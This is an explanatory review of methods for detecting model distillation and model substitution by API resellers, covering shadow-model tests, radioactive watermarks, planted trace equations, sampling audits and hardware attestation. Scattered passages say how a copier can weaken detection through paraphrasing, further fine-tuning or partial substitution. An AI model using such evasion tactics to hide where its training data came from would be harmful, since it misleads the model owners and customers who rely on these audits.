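*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) tests whether a student was trained on one specific teacher's outputs, instead of choosing the teacher from a list of candidates. In the main experiment, the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the students being tested were versions of Llama-3.2-3B. To learn how students trained with and without the teacher's outputs behave, Chen and Du fine-tuned 50 "shadow models" on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers that didn't come from the teacher. For each of 500 questions, they measured how well every model predicted the teacher's reasoning, then calculated whether the tested student's result was more typical of the first group or the second.

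On a single question, a randomly chosen distilled model outscored a randomly chosen independent one only about 67 per cent of the time. Over $N$ independent questions, however, the total difference grows with $N$, while the random noise grows only with $\sqrt{N}$. If the results on each question follow a normal distribution, 67 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations, which would grow to about 14 standard deviations over 500 independent questions. The questions aren't truly independent, but the totals for the two groups did separate completely, and the test classified every model correctly. The two groups were even further apart when teacher and student both came from the Qwen family.

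The result comes with a p-value, which Rawat and colleagues' teacher ranking alone doesn't provide for an unknown suspect. If $m$ of the $M$ independent shadows look at least as guilty as the suspect, it is

$$\frac{1+m}{M+1}$$

With 50 shadows, the p-value can't go below 1/51, or about 0.02, however strong the evidence is. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 independent shadows. The method also works without probabilities, because it did equally well when the researchers recorded only whether the suspect's most likely next token matched the teacher's.

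The p-value is valid only under the strong assumption that an innocent suspect would behave like the independent shadows. Chen and Du used the same base model and training procedure for suspects and shadows. They also assume that the auditor has questions the suspect trained on, perhaps from the provider's logs. They had no control group of students trained on another teacher's reasoning. Such a student might predict this teacher's reasoning better than a model trained on reference answers does, and the test could then wrongly flag it as a copy. Stanton and colleagues' image experiments needed such a control for the same reason.

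*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses the suspect's weights to create artificial inputs about which the suspect is very confident, then checks which candidate teacher responds to them most similarly. It needs neither an earlier version of the suspect nor its training data. With 100 such inputs, the method identified the correct teacher out of four for 87 per cent of students on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It also worked well on image generators, but the researchers haven't tried it on language models.

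| Test | What the tester needs | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Suspect's token probabilities, an earlier version of it and the candidates' full text | 26 language models from four known teachers | Named the teacher of all 26 and confirmed copying in 19 |
| Chen and Du | The suspect's training questions and base model, and 100 shadow models | Two pairs of teacher and student models | No errors in the main experiment |
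| Shi and colleagues | Suspect's weights and the candidates' outputs | Image classifiers and image generators | 87 per cent correct on CIFAR-10 with 100 inputs |

Restyling or paraphrasing the teacher's text before training can weaken the evidence in both of the language-model tests, though it doesn't always remove it.

### Students trained on their own ranked samples

The three teams' language-model students all learned directly from text that a teacher wrote, so it is unknown whether the tests would work on reward-ranked fine-tuning, where a student writes its own samples and trains on the best-scored ones. If a checking program scores the samples, there is no teacher to identify, but a teacher model may do the scoring instead. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade responses against marking schemes, but it bases this claim on account activity, not on a test of DeepSeek's models.

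There is reason to expect a weak signal. The best of $K$ samples can be a particular response $y$ only if at least one of the $K$ draws produced it, so

$$P(\text{best}=y)\le K\,p(y)$$

where $p$ is now the student's own distribution before training. If the student learns the selected distribution exactly, no response can become more than $K$ times as probable in one round, and its log-probability can rise by at most $\ln K$. For $K=16$ that is 2.77 nats. Spread over a 500-token answer from the teacher, it adds at most 0.0055 to the score per token, about a twelfth of the 0.067 threshold in Rawat and colleagues' controlled experiments. Ten rounds could add at most 0.055.

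Real fine-tuning doesn't follow the selected distribution exactly and could move the student further. The margin might also widen if the other candidates' text became less probable. But the calculation suggests that a test that easily detects copied text could miss a student that learned only from the teacher's grades. Shi and colleagues found a similar limit with image classifiers. When the teacher's outputs had less than half the weight in the training loss, a student could be no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model.

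It is harder to predict whether the teacher can be identified when training methods are combined. A student might first train on the teacher's worked solutions and then train for many rounds on its own solutions. The first stage should leave a detectable trace, but later rounds could obscure it, and Rawat and colleagues tested only students whose last stage was training on the teacher's text. On-policy distillation is also untested, although it should be easier to detect because it trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every token.

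Researchers could settle much of this by training two groups of students on samples the students generate themselves, with the suspected teacher choosing the best samples for one group and a different model choosing for the other. A useful provenance test would have to tell the groups apart. Testing whether the students share the teacher's biases as a judge, such as a preference for long answers, might work better than comparing their text with the teacher's, since the teacher influenced the first group only through its choices.

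## Watermarks that survive training

The owner of a teacher model can make its students easier to recognise by adding a secret pattern, or watermark, to the teacher's text before anyone copies it. Without a watermark, it is hard to distinguish copying from shared ancestry, but a model is unlikely to favour a secret pattern unless it learned from marked text.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a widely used watermarking scheme in 2023. Before the teacher generates each token, the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every green token. The split looks random without the key, but anyone who has it can rebuild the split at every position in a text and count the green tokens.

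If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and $G$ of the text's $T$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that 51.5 per cent of a text's tokens are green. Over 1,000 independent tokens, $z$ is about 0.95, which an unmarked text would reach about one time in six. Over 10,000, the same share gives a $z$ of 3.0, which an unmarked text would reach about one time in 740. A faint mark can therefore be good evidence if the tester has enough independent tokens. Repeats of the same phrase add no new evidence.

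The bonus does little harm when several words would fit. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, a bonus of 2 raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.88. But if the only correct word is red and has a probability of 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 belongs to green words, the same bonus raises the chance of a wrong word from 1 to 7 per cent. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, found that a bonus of 2 cut a small reasoning model's score on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K from 88.8 to 71.2 per cent.

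### Marks that keep the average probabilities

Some schemes avoid this bias by changing only the source of the random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on a rule in which the key and the preceding tokens give each candidate $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the highest value of

$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

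where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. If "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and a keyed number of 0.5, and "grey" has 0.4 and 0.7, the values are 0.31 and 0.41, so the software writes "grey". Averaged over all possible keys, "overcast" still wins 60 per cent of the time.

To detect the mark, the tester adds up $-\ln(1-R)$ for the tokens in a text. The average per token is 1 in unmarked text, and 1.5 at points in marked text where two words were equally likely. It stays at 1 where only one word was possible, so the mark is weak in exact calculations and computer code.

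In 6,000 side-by-side comparisons across five languages, people saw no difference in quality between TextSeal's text and unmarked text. The basic rule always gives the same response to the same prompt, so TextSeal switches at random between two keys to restore some variety. Claude's watermark is of the same type, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic introduced it to comply with the European Union's rules on marking AI-generated text, but a student model can also pick up this type of watermark from its training text.

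### How a student inherits the mark

Training on a teacher's text moves the student towards the distribution that produced the text, including any bias from the watermark. If the marked teacher writes "grey" after "cold and" 88 per cent of the time instead of 50, a student that learns the text well will do the same. Schemes that keep the average probabilities unchanged can also leave a trace, because the average is over all possible keys and the owner uses just one or two. With so few keys, the teacher tends to choose the same words after the same context.

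In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether models inherit watermarks from their training text. A watermark is "radioactive" if a test can detect it in a model trained on the watermarked text. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned the older LLaMA-7B on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text.

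The ordinary watermark test works badly on arbitrary text from the student. The green lists for different contexts are unrelated, so the student prefers green-listed words only after word sequences it saw in marked text. The researchers therefore tested the student in contexts taken from the teacher's marked output. The table shows how strong the evidence was, and how much of the training data had to be marked, under four kinds of access. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong from a student that never trained on marked text.

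| What the owner can see | Owner has the answers it sent to the copier | Owner has only similar text |
|---|---|---|
| The student's token probabilities | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| The student's text only | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | Below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

The text-only test used about 1.5 million tokens of the student's answers and scored 600,000 of them. At $4 per million tokens, all 1.5 million would cost $6.

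The researchers discarded the rest. They skipped tokens that followed word sequences missing from the teacher's marked text, which made the test more sensitive. They also removed repeated phrases to avoid false alarms, because a student often repeats phrases from its prompt, and here the prompts contained marked text. For models that had never trained on marked text, removing repeats raised the text-only test's average p-value from below 10⁻³⁰ to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from a sound test.

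Detection also depends on how many preceding tokens determine the green list. In an experiment where all the training text was marked, the p-value rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token to 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four, because longer sequences recur less often. Sander and colleagues used two tokens in their main tests, since a very short context can bias the text.

The watermark did not noticeably affect the student models' test scores. But these students got only about 11 per cent of GSM8K problems right, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a loss like the one Ma and colleagues saw in a model that was much better at math.

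Even a tiny p-value doesn't show how the marked text reached the student. Sander and colleagues mention that paid data workers sometimes use a chatbot to do their tasks, and a developer might also collect marked text from the web without knowing where it came from.

Other teams have found that students can learn marks well enough to reproduce them in their own text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token. In that study, the test flagged about 80 per cent of the texts written by a conventional student fine-tuned on 40,000 marked passages, compared with 1.4 per cent or less for students of unmarked teachers. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that students can learn to write strongly marked text but need many more examples to learn marks with little distortion.

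### Antidistillation fingerprinting

A green-list bonus is the same for every green token, including tokens a student will probably never write. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the mark where a student is likely to absorb it. The owner doesn't know which model a copier will train, so the method uses a small open model as a proxy for the student. For each candidate token, it estimates how much training on that token would raise the proxy's total probability for green tokens.

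An exact calculation would be too slow. The researchers assume that all directions in the space of logits matter about equally, which is exactly true when training changes only the proxy's last layer. The adjustment to the teacher's logit for token $t$ is then proportional to

$$\Delta_t=q_t\,(g_t-L)$$

where $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $g_t$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and $L$ is the proxy's total probability for green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first and last are green. $L$ is 0.55, and the adjustments are +0.225, −0.165, −0.083 and +0.023. The more probable green token gets ten times the push of the other, while an ordinary green list would push both equally.

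To test a suspect, the owner needs the key, fresh marked answers from the teacher and either the suspect's probabilities or samples of its text. The p-value comes from a deliberately cautious formula,

$$p=e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

where $g$ is the share of green tokens over $n$ contexts. With half the vocabulary green, a share of 51.5 per cent over 10,000 contexts gives 0.011, about eight times the figure from the $z$ test.

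Xu and colleagues compared the new method with a green list on GSM8K, open-ended conversations from OASST1 and short programming problems from MBPP. In one GSM8K example, at the same teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.09 with the green list and 0.01 with the new method. They measured quality on OASST1 by the probability the unmarked teacher assigned to the marked text, and on MBPP by the share of programs that passed their tests. On both, the new method gave stronger evidence for the same loss of quality. Its advantage on MBPP disappeared when the tester had the student's exact training data.

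A p-value of 0.01 is weak grounds for an accusation if a company tests many suspects. In another experiment on GSM8K, the researchers ran 100 trials each with students of the marked and unmarked teachers. When they had only the student's text, and the student came from a different family than the proxy, the method detected 55 per cent of the marked students with no false alarms, compared with 24 per cent for the green list. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because there were only 100 trials with unmarked teachers.

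The watermark greatly reduced the quality of the teacher's answers. The marked teacher got 67 per cent of the GSM8K problems right in that experiment, while Ma and colleagues measured 88.8 per cent for the same model without a mark, under slightly different conditions. An owner could spare ordinary customers this loss by marking only the responses to accounts it suspects of copying. But the copier's training data might then mix marked and unmarked text, and both methods weaken as the marked share falls.

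### Watermark Basins

Counting marked tokens works only if the student returns to the same short word sequences that carried the mark. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, look instead at how a text would change a model that trained on it. They first trained the same base model on marked and on unmarked solutions, and compared the changes in its weights. Most of the change was due to learning mathematics, but the marked text added a small component that depended on the key. Their test looks for that component without access to the student's weights:

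1. The tester chooses a subject that the student seems to have copied, such as mathematics, and collects its answers to about 1,900 questions.
2. The teacher answers 512 other questions with the real key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys that the owner has never used.
3. A small fixed model, the probe, processes all the answers. For each set, the software calculates the average direction in which training on those answers would move the probe's weights.
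4. The software removes the 100 directions in which text from 43 unmarked models varies most, since these mainly reflect the subject and the format.
5. The software ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the student's. The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000.

Chen and Du's shadow models give a p-value in the same way, but each shadow model has to be trained separately, while a decoy key needs only more text from the teacher. Preparing all 1,000 keys took about 450 chip-hours, or $900 at $2 an hour. Testing each suspect model then took about 1.6 chip-hours, plus the cost of its answers.

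Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students, from 24 starting models, on mathematics solutions watermarked with TextSeal. The table shows the percentage of students they detected at a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The token-counting test is the text-only test from 2024.

| Preceding tokens that determine the mark | Watermark Basins | Token counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 29 |
| 2 | 66 | 12 |
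| 3 | 45 | 1 |

With three preceding tokens, students built on Qwen3-8B-Base scored 87 per cent on GSM8K, yet the test caught only 24 per cent of them. The researchers therefore go too far when they say that the test mostly missed students that had failed to learn the mathematics, and so a copier could escape it only by giving up the skill.

The false-alarm rate is exact only as an average over randomly chosen keys, so the rate for an owner's particular key may differ. At a nominal rate of 5 per cent, the median key falsely matched 4.3 per cent of the unmarked test cases, but the worst key matched 23 to 26 per cent. Chance explains some of this variation, but perfectly calibrated keys would rarely have produced a worst case above 13.5 per cent. An owner should therefore test its key on models known not to have been trained on its watermarked output before relying on a match.

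Watermarking did little harm to the text. Students trained on watermarked solutions did about as well at mathematics as one trained on unmarked solutions, and the share of the teacher's solutions that passed a quality filter changed by at most 8 percentage points.

The tester must also guess correctly what the student copied. With three preceding tokens and a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test caught 83 per cent of students on new questions from the dataset they had trained on, 38 per cent on another set of competition problems and 10 per cent on GSM8K. On programming and general chat it did little or no better than chance, so a negative result in one subject is weak evidence against copying in another.

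Detection was also no better than chance when at most 10 per cent of the training examples were marked, but it exceeded 90 per cent when three-quarters were marked. The main experiments used unusually large adapters, of rank 512. With the rank-16 adapters that *WoE Wrote It?* used, the test detected only 16 per cent of students.

### Trace rewriting

Ma and colleagues plant a made-up fact instead of a statistical pattern. A second language model rewrites the teacher's reasoning traces, keeping the logical steps and the final answer, and inserts an arbitrary equation such as "x137 = 666" into 10 per cent of them. The tester later prompts the suspected model with the first half of the equation and checks whether it completes the second. The test requires only the secret equation and a few text responses.

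The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b did the rewriting. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials on GSM8K in which the test reported a mark.

| Student | Marked, 5 queries | Marked, 20 queries | Unmarked, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 100 | 0 |

Five queries produced no false alarms. In the same experiment, a green-list watermark was almost useless on the Llama students, but 20 responses contain far too little text to test a faint statistical mark fairly.

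The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8 to 91.0 per cent, and in related experiments the researchers found that the rewriting model had corrected some of the teacher's errors. An owner whose best model is already the teacher may not get this benefit, and would have to pay for every trace to be written twice. Accuracy also doesn't measure all the harm to customers, since one trace in ten contains a meaningless equation.

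The same approach can make traces less useful for training. Rewriting them in dense technical language cut the accuracy of a Llama-3.2-3B student on GSM8K from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent, while the teacher's own accuracy rose slightly. On competition problems, a language model rated the quality of the rewritten traces 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the originals. Ma and colleagues did not report quality scores for the traces with planted equations.

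### Marks in a teacher's scores

Reward-ranked fine-tuning can copy a teacher's preferences without using any of its text, so a watermark in the text wouldn't reach the student. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts the watermark in the teacher's scores instead. Students trained on these scores picked up a detectable preference for certain answer forms and ways of solving problems, and this preference extended beyond the data used to plant it.

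The preference in the scores may not need to be large, because keeping only the best-scored samples amplifies it.

### How well the marks last

Watermarks remain detectable after some ordinary changes to a distilled student but not others. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, mild compression that left the student usable reduced detection by at most three percentage points, and most students remained detectable after further reinforcement learning. Further supervised fine-tuning on unmarked programming and science solutions reduced detection to about chance. A test that used the student's weights and its original training text still identified most of these students, but Chang and colleagues note in an appendix that this shows the student had memorized the text, not that the watermark survived.

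Further training had less effect on the 2024 test. After a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, still very strong evidence. That test also used the student's probabilities. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* reports that students can lose the ability to write watermarked text when they train on normal text. *Radioactive Feedback* found that its watermark was still detectable after continued training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it further.

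Paraphrasing the teacher's text before training can weaken a statistical watermark, sometimes so much that text-based tests can't detect it. Ma and colleagues' planted equation survived the paraphrasing they tried. They assume that the copier doesn't know the equation, so an owner who reveals it to prove copying would presumably need a new one for the next case.

A watermark does not help with text that the copier collected before the owner started marking. Anthropic announced Claude's watermark in August 2026 and has been adding it to older models since then. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that some older models may not carry it reliably under certain settings. A student trained on Claude's answers from early 2026 would inherit no such mark, so an investigator would have to rely on other evidence.

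## Checking whether a service runs the model it advertises

A reseller can save a lot of money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists March 2026 prices of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $2.20 for the open model GLM-5. A reseller that charged for Opus but answered with GLM-5 would save 91 per cent of its output costs. Replacing one response in ten would still save about 9 per cent, and customers would be much less likely to notice.

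A customer sees the text, the time it took to arrive, the number of tokens on the bill and occasionally some token probabilities. The response also includes a model name, but the service fills that in itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers, counting each model sold by each service as one endpoint. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

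Some of these matches may be mistakes. Four of the 11 pointed to a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and a reseller has little financial reason to make that swap. LLMmap also identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers whose versions had done so badly on medical questions. Those resellers may have run the right model with different settings, or LLMmap may have missed a substitution.

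### Comparing two sets of samples

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the tester tries to disprove. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the null hypothesis that the service and the genuine model have the same distribution of responses. The tester sends both the same prompts, several times each, and measures how similar the responses are by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character. The test statistic is

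$$M=a_{GG}+a_{SS}-2a_{GS}$$

where $a_{GG}$ is the average similarity between two genuine responses to the same prompt, $a_{SS}$ is the average between two of the service's responses, and $a_{GS}$ is the average between one of each. If the first two averages are 12 characters and the third is 10, $M$ is 4. If the models are the same, $M$ should be close to zero. To find out how large $M$ could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

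With a query budget of 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent against compressed and watermarked versions of the genuine model. It detected a swap to a different model every time, except between some members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75 per cent.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. An endpoint can differ even if the service hasn't substituted another model. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, but the sample responses suggest that their text was simply less varied, which a lower temperature could explain.

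*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one response from the service to each prompt, so the tester can use ordinary user questions without raising suspicion by repeating them. The tester runs the genuine model on their own computer to generate 100 responses to each prompt. They score all 101 responses by how far down the genuine model's list of likely next tokens each chosen token was, then find where the service's response ranks. If the service runs the genuine model, its response is another draw from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. If the service's responses to 30 out of 100 prompts rank in the top tenth, where the tester expected about 10, the service is probably running something else.

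With 100 paid requests, Zhu and colleagues' test was better than Gao and colleagues' at detecting compressed, 4-bit copies of three small models, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit copies of two of those models. Zhu and colleagues also found that Gao and colleagues' test rejected one service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each response. Restoring the space cut the rejection rate to 21 per cent.

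Both tests look for a change in the overall distribution, so they struggle when a service replaces only a few responses. Suppose a service sends a share $\rho$ of requests to a substitute. In Gao and colleagues' test, the expected value of $M$ is then

$$M_{\text{mixed}}=\rho^2 M_{\text{full}}$$

Replacing one response in ten reduces the signal to 1 per cent of what a full substitution would produce.

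### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL*, which accepts any legitimate combination of settings, relies on a difference between honest variation and partial substitution. An unusual temperature makes all of a service's responses a little more or less surprising to the genuine model, while a substitute that answers a few requests makes only those responses stand out. The test scores each response with

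$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gives to token $t$, $H_t$ is the value that the model would produce on average at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. The software finds the temperature at which the scores average closest to zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. The service fails if it has more of these than the genuine model usually produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In the main experiments, the limit was between five and eight responses out of 200.

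The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints they had reason to think were honest, and none failed more than 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. When a substitute wrote 10 per cent of 200 responses, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. With the same range of legitimate settings, the two older tests never detected the closest substitutes on short responses.

Audit results depend heavily on which settings are treated as legitimate. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, the model developer's own service failed 27 per cent of audits. A service that openly adds its own default instructions still failed 79 per cent of audits with short responses and 99 per cent with long ones. With long responses, audits detected one older version of the genuine model at most 7 per cent of the time, even when it wrote 100 of the 400 responses.

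*API-TAIL* and the rank-based test both need the genuine model's weights. Outside testers can't run closed models such as Claude or GPT locally, so they have to compare the service with one they trust, usually the developer's own.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang, Feng and colleagues designed a test for this situation. It asks about obscure numerical facts, perhaps the height of a little-known mountain. Most models know the common facts, and a model's answers about the most obscure ones change from one attempt to the next. For some facts in between, a model reliably repeats one answer that other models often don't give. A consistent wrong answer identifies a model as well as a correct one does.

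The test has three stages:

1. The trusted service proposes questions, and the tester keeps those it answers consistently when the instructions and settings change.
2. The tester asks the trusted service the questions again, counts how often it contradicts its earlier answers, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that error rate.
3. The tester asks the suspect service the same questions and rejects it if it disagrees significantly more often than the limit allows.

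Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave inconsistent answers to three of 224 questions (1.3 per cent). The 99 per cent upper limit on its inconsistency rate is about 4.4 per cent, and a suspect model that answers all the questions fails if it disagrees on 16 or more.

The researchers tried the test on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price range. It falsely rejected none of the 16 genuine controls, and none of the 28 controls in a later round with new questions. The absence of false alarms in 44 controls is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent.

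The test also remained accurate under changes that made rival tests unreliable. Across six combinations of instructions, temperature and added documents, it detected all 60 substitutions and passed all 30 genuine services, while Gao and colleagues' test rejected 29 of the 30. It was less sensitive when the service sent only some requests to a substitute. In simulations with two rounds of questions, a much cheaper substitute had to handle 15 to 34 per cent of requests, depending on the models, before the test detected it 95 per cent of the time. For substitutes of similar quality, the range was 22 to 55 per cent.

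In an audit of six reseller platforms, seven of 28 endpoints failed, and six of the seven sold Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The low-priced version failed on five of them and the higher-priced version on one, as one would expect if some resellers were cutting costs. But the researchers point out that a failure shows only that the answers differ from the reference. Finding the cause takes other evidence.

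### One-word answers

Much simpler questions can also distinguish models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models 10 tasks, such as flipping a coin or naming a random number, colour, animal or city. Each task was posed in four languages, and most models answered each version 30 times. The answers were far from random. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 returned 47 most often.

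Bruckner compared the answer distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the $\beta=0.5$ case of the family of divergences that Agarwal and colleagues used for distillation. Measured in bits, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

| What Bruckner compared | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model from two providers | 0.227 |
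| Two different models | 0.463 |

Changing the provider moved the fingerprint about half as far as changing the model, but the ranges overlapped. In 10 of 34 comparisons between providers of the same model, the distance was larger than the smallest 5 per cent of distances between different models. Some of those providers may have served a different model, but new weights, compression or different software could also explain the gap.

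With all 40 combinations of task and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it rejects 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepts 7.3 per cent of impostors. If 10 of 100 services were cheating, it would flag about nine of them, along with six or seven of the 90 honest ones, so a service that fails should be tested further before anyone accuses it of cheating. The true error rate is probably higher, because both halves of the genuine data came from the same mix of providers.

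The method also needs a model's immediate answer, so Bruckner excluded models whose hidden reasoning can't be turned off. These include some of the models people would most like to check.

The table gives the cost of one audit. None of the figures include labour.

| Test | What the tester needs | Size of the audit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Samples from the genuine model | 200 to 250 requests | Under $1 |
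| Zhu and colleagues | The genuine model's weights | 100 requests | 100 short responses, plus 10,000 generated locally |
| *API-TAIL* | The genuine model's weights | 200 requests | Under $0.16, plus two to eight minutes on one chip |
| Fang, Feng and colleagues | A trusted service | 105 to 681 questions for the original 16 models | $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Bruckner | A trusted service | 240 one-word requests, for a 9.5 per cent error rate | A few cents at most |

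Fang, Feng and colleagues also spent $7.07 to create questions for six expensive models, but a tester can reuse the questions until the model changes.

### Local and general imitation

All of these tests sample a tiny part of a model's behaviour, and a student may match its teacher there without matching it anywhere else. Imitating the teacher on a short list of predictable prompts is much easier than imitating it in general, because the student has few answers to learn. A small student doesn't have the capacity to match its teacher across every subject, language and level of difficulty that customers might bring.

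Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, found that small models passed some identity tests more often after cheap adaptation, but their benchmark scores stayed near those of the unadapted models.

New questions can expose a student that matches the teacher only on a narrow set of questions. Suppose a student always passes a published test by giving the teacher's answer to all 20 questions, but matches the teacher on only 70 per cent of other questions of the same kind. If the teacher repeats its own answers 95 per cent of the time, then on 50 new questions the student would differ from the teacher's answers about 15 times, while the genuine model would differ two or three times.

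Bruckner argues that a service that matched a model's answers to arbitrary everyday prompts would in effect be running that model. That seems right for everyday prompts in general but too optimistic for one-word answers, because a small model can also prefer the number 47. Obscure facts should be harder to imitate. Student models learn few facts even from hundreds of thousands of the teacher's worked solutions, so questions about facts missing from a student's training would probably expose it. Nobody has yet tested this on students trained on the output of the model they were imitating.

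### Difficult tasks and sample sizes

A customer who pays for a strong model mainly wants its skill, so a check should include tasks that a cheaper model can't do. At one reseller, the endpoint advertised as GPT-4o-mini matched the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues tested both models themselves.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 44.6 | 42.9 |
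| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 14.4 | 3.3 |

To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference at a 5 per cent significance level, a tester would need about 14,000 GPQA-style science questions for each model, but only about 100 competition problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the tester would need others of similar difficulty. Long reasoning also makes hard problems expensive. If a model writes 9,000 tokens per problem, 100 problems cost $22.50 at $25 per million tokens, far more than any audit in the table above. A low score also doesn't prove substitution, because the service might have limited how long the model could reason.

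Style tests and difficult tasks therefore work best together. A student trained to imitate the teacher's style may still fail the mathematics. An unrelated model with similar skill may pass the mathematics but answer the obscure questions differently.

The number of samples should depend on the suspected substitute and how often the service might use it. In *API-TAIL*'s hardest short-response experiment, increasing the number of requests from 200 to 400 raised the chance of detecting 10 per cent substitution from 33 to 62 per cent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes running a small pilot before setting the budget, to predict how difficult the audit will be. Its method costs little, but it wrongly rejected four of 16 genuine services in Fang, Feng and colleagues' comparison.

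A service can also change models after it passes an audit, so repeated small audits with new prompts at unpredictable times are more useful than one large audit.

### Proof from the hardware

A service could avoid the need for statistics by proving which model it ran. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the owner of the machine can't secretly alter. Checking a model this way involves four steps:

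1. The hardware computes a hash of the software and model weights as they load. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the data changes.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with one that the model's developer has published.
4. The isolated software signs each response with its own key, which the chip's signature also covers.

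Without the last step, a service could show proof from one machine and answer from another. A developer can publish a hash without revealing the weights, so the method could also work for closed models. It could detect an 8-bit copy, which the sampling tests often miss, and would cover every response instead of a few hundred.

The main obstacle is that the service has to cooperate. It needs suitable chips and software and has to accept some loss of speed. A reseller can offer this proof only if the company that runs the model provides it. Customers also have to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip's design. The hash must cover the default instructions and other settings as well as the weights, or the service could change the model's behaviour without changing the hash.

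Cryptographic proofs can show, without relying on a trusted chip, that a particular model produced a particular output, but they require far more computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. Researchers have since developed proofs for language models, but these also need the service's cooperation.

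## Detecting copying from a provider's traffic

The provider of a closed teacher model has evidence that outside testers can't get. Outsiders can only query the finished student, while the provider can read the prompts people sent to the teacher, often before the student exists. The provider also knows when each account was opened, how its owner pays, which network addresses it uses and how much text it buys.

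### Innocent requests, suspicious patterns

A copier's request usually looks like any other customer's. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic gives an approximate example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, which many honest customers also want. The pattern became clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

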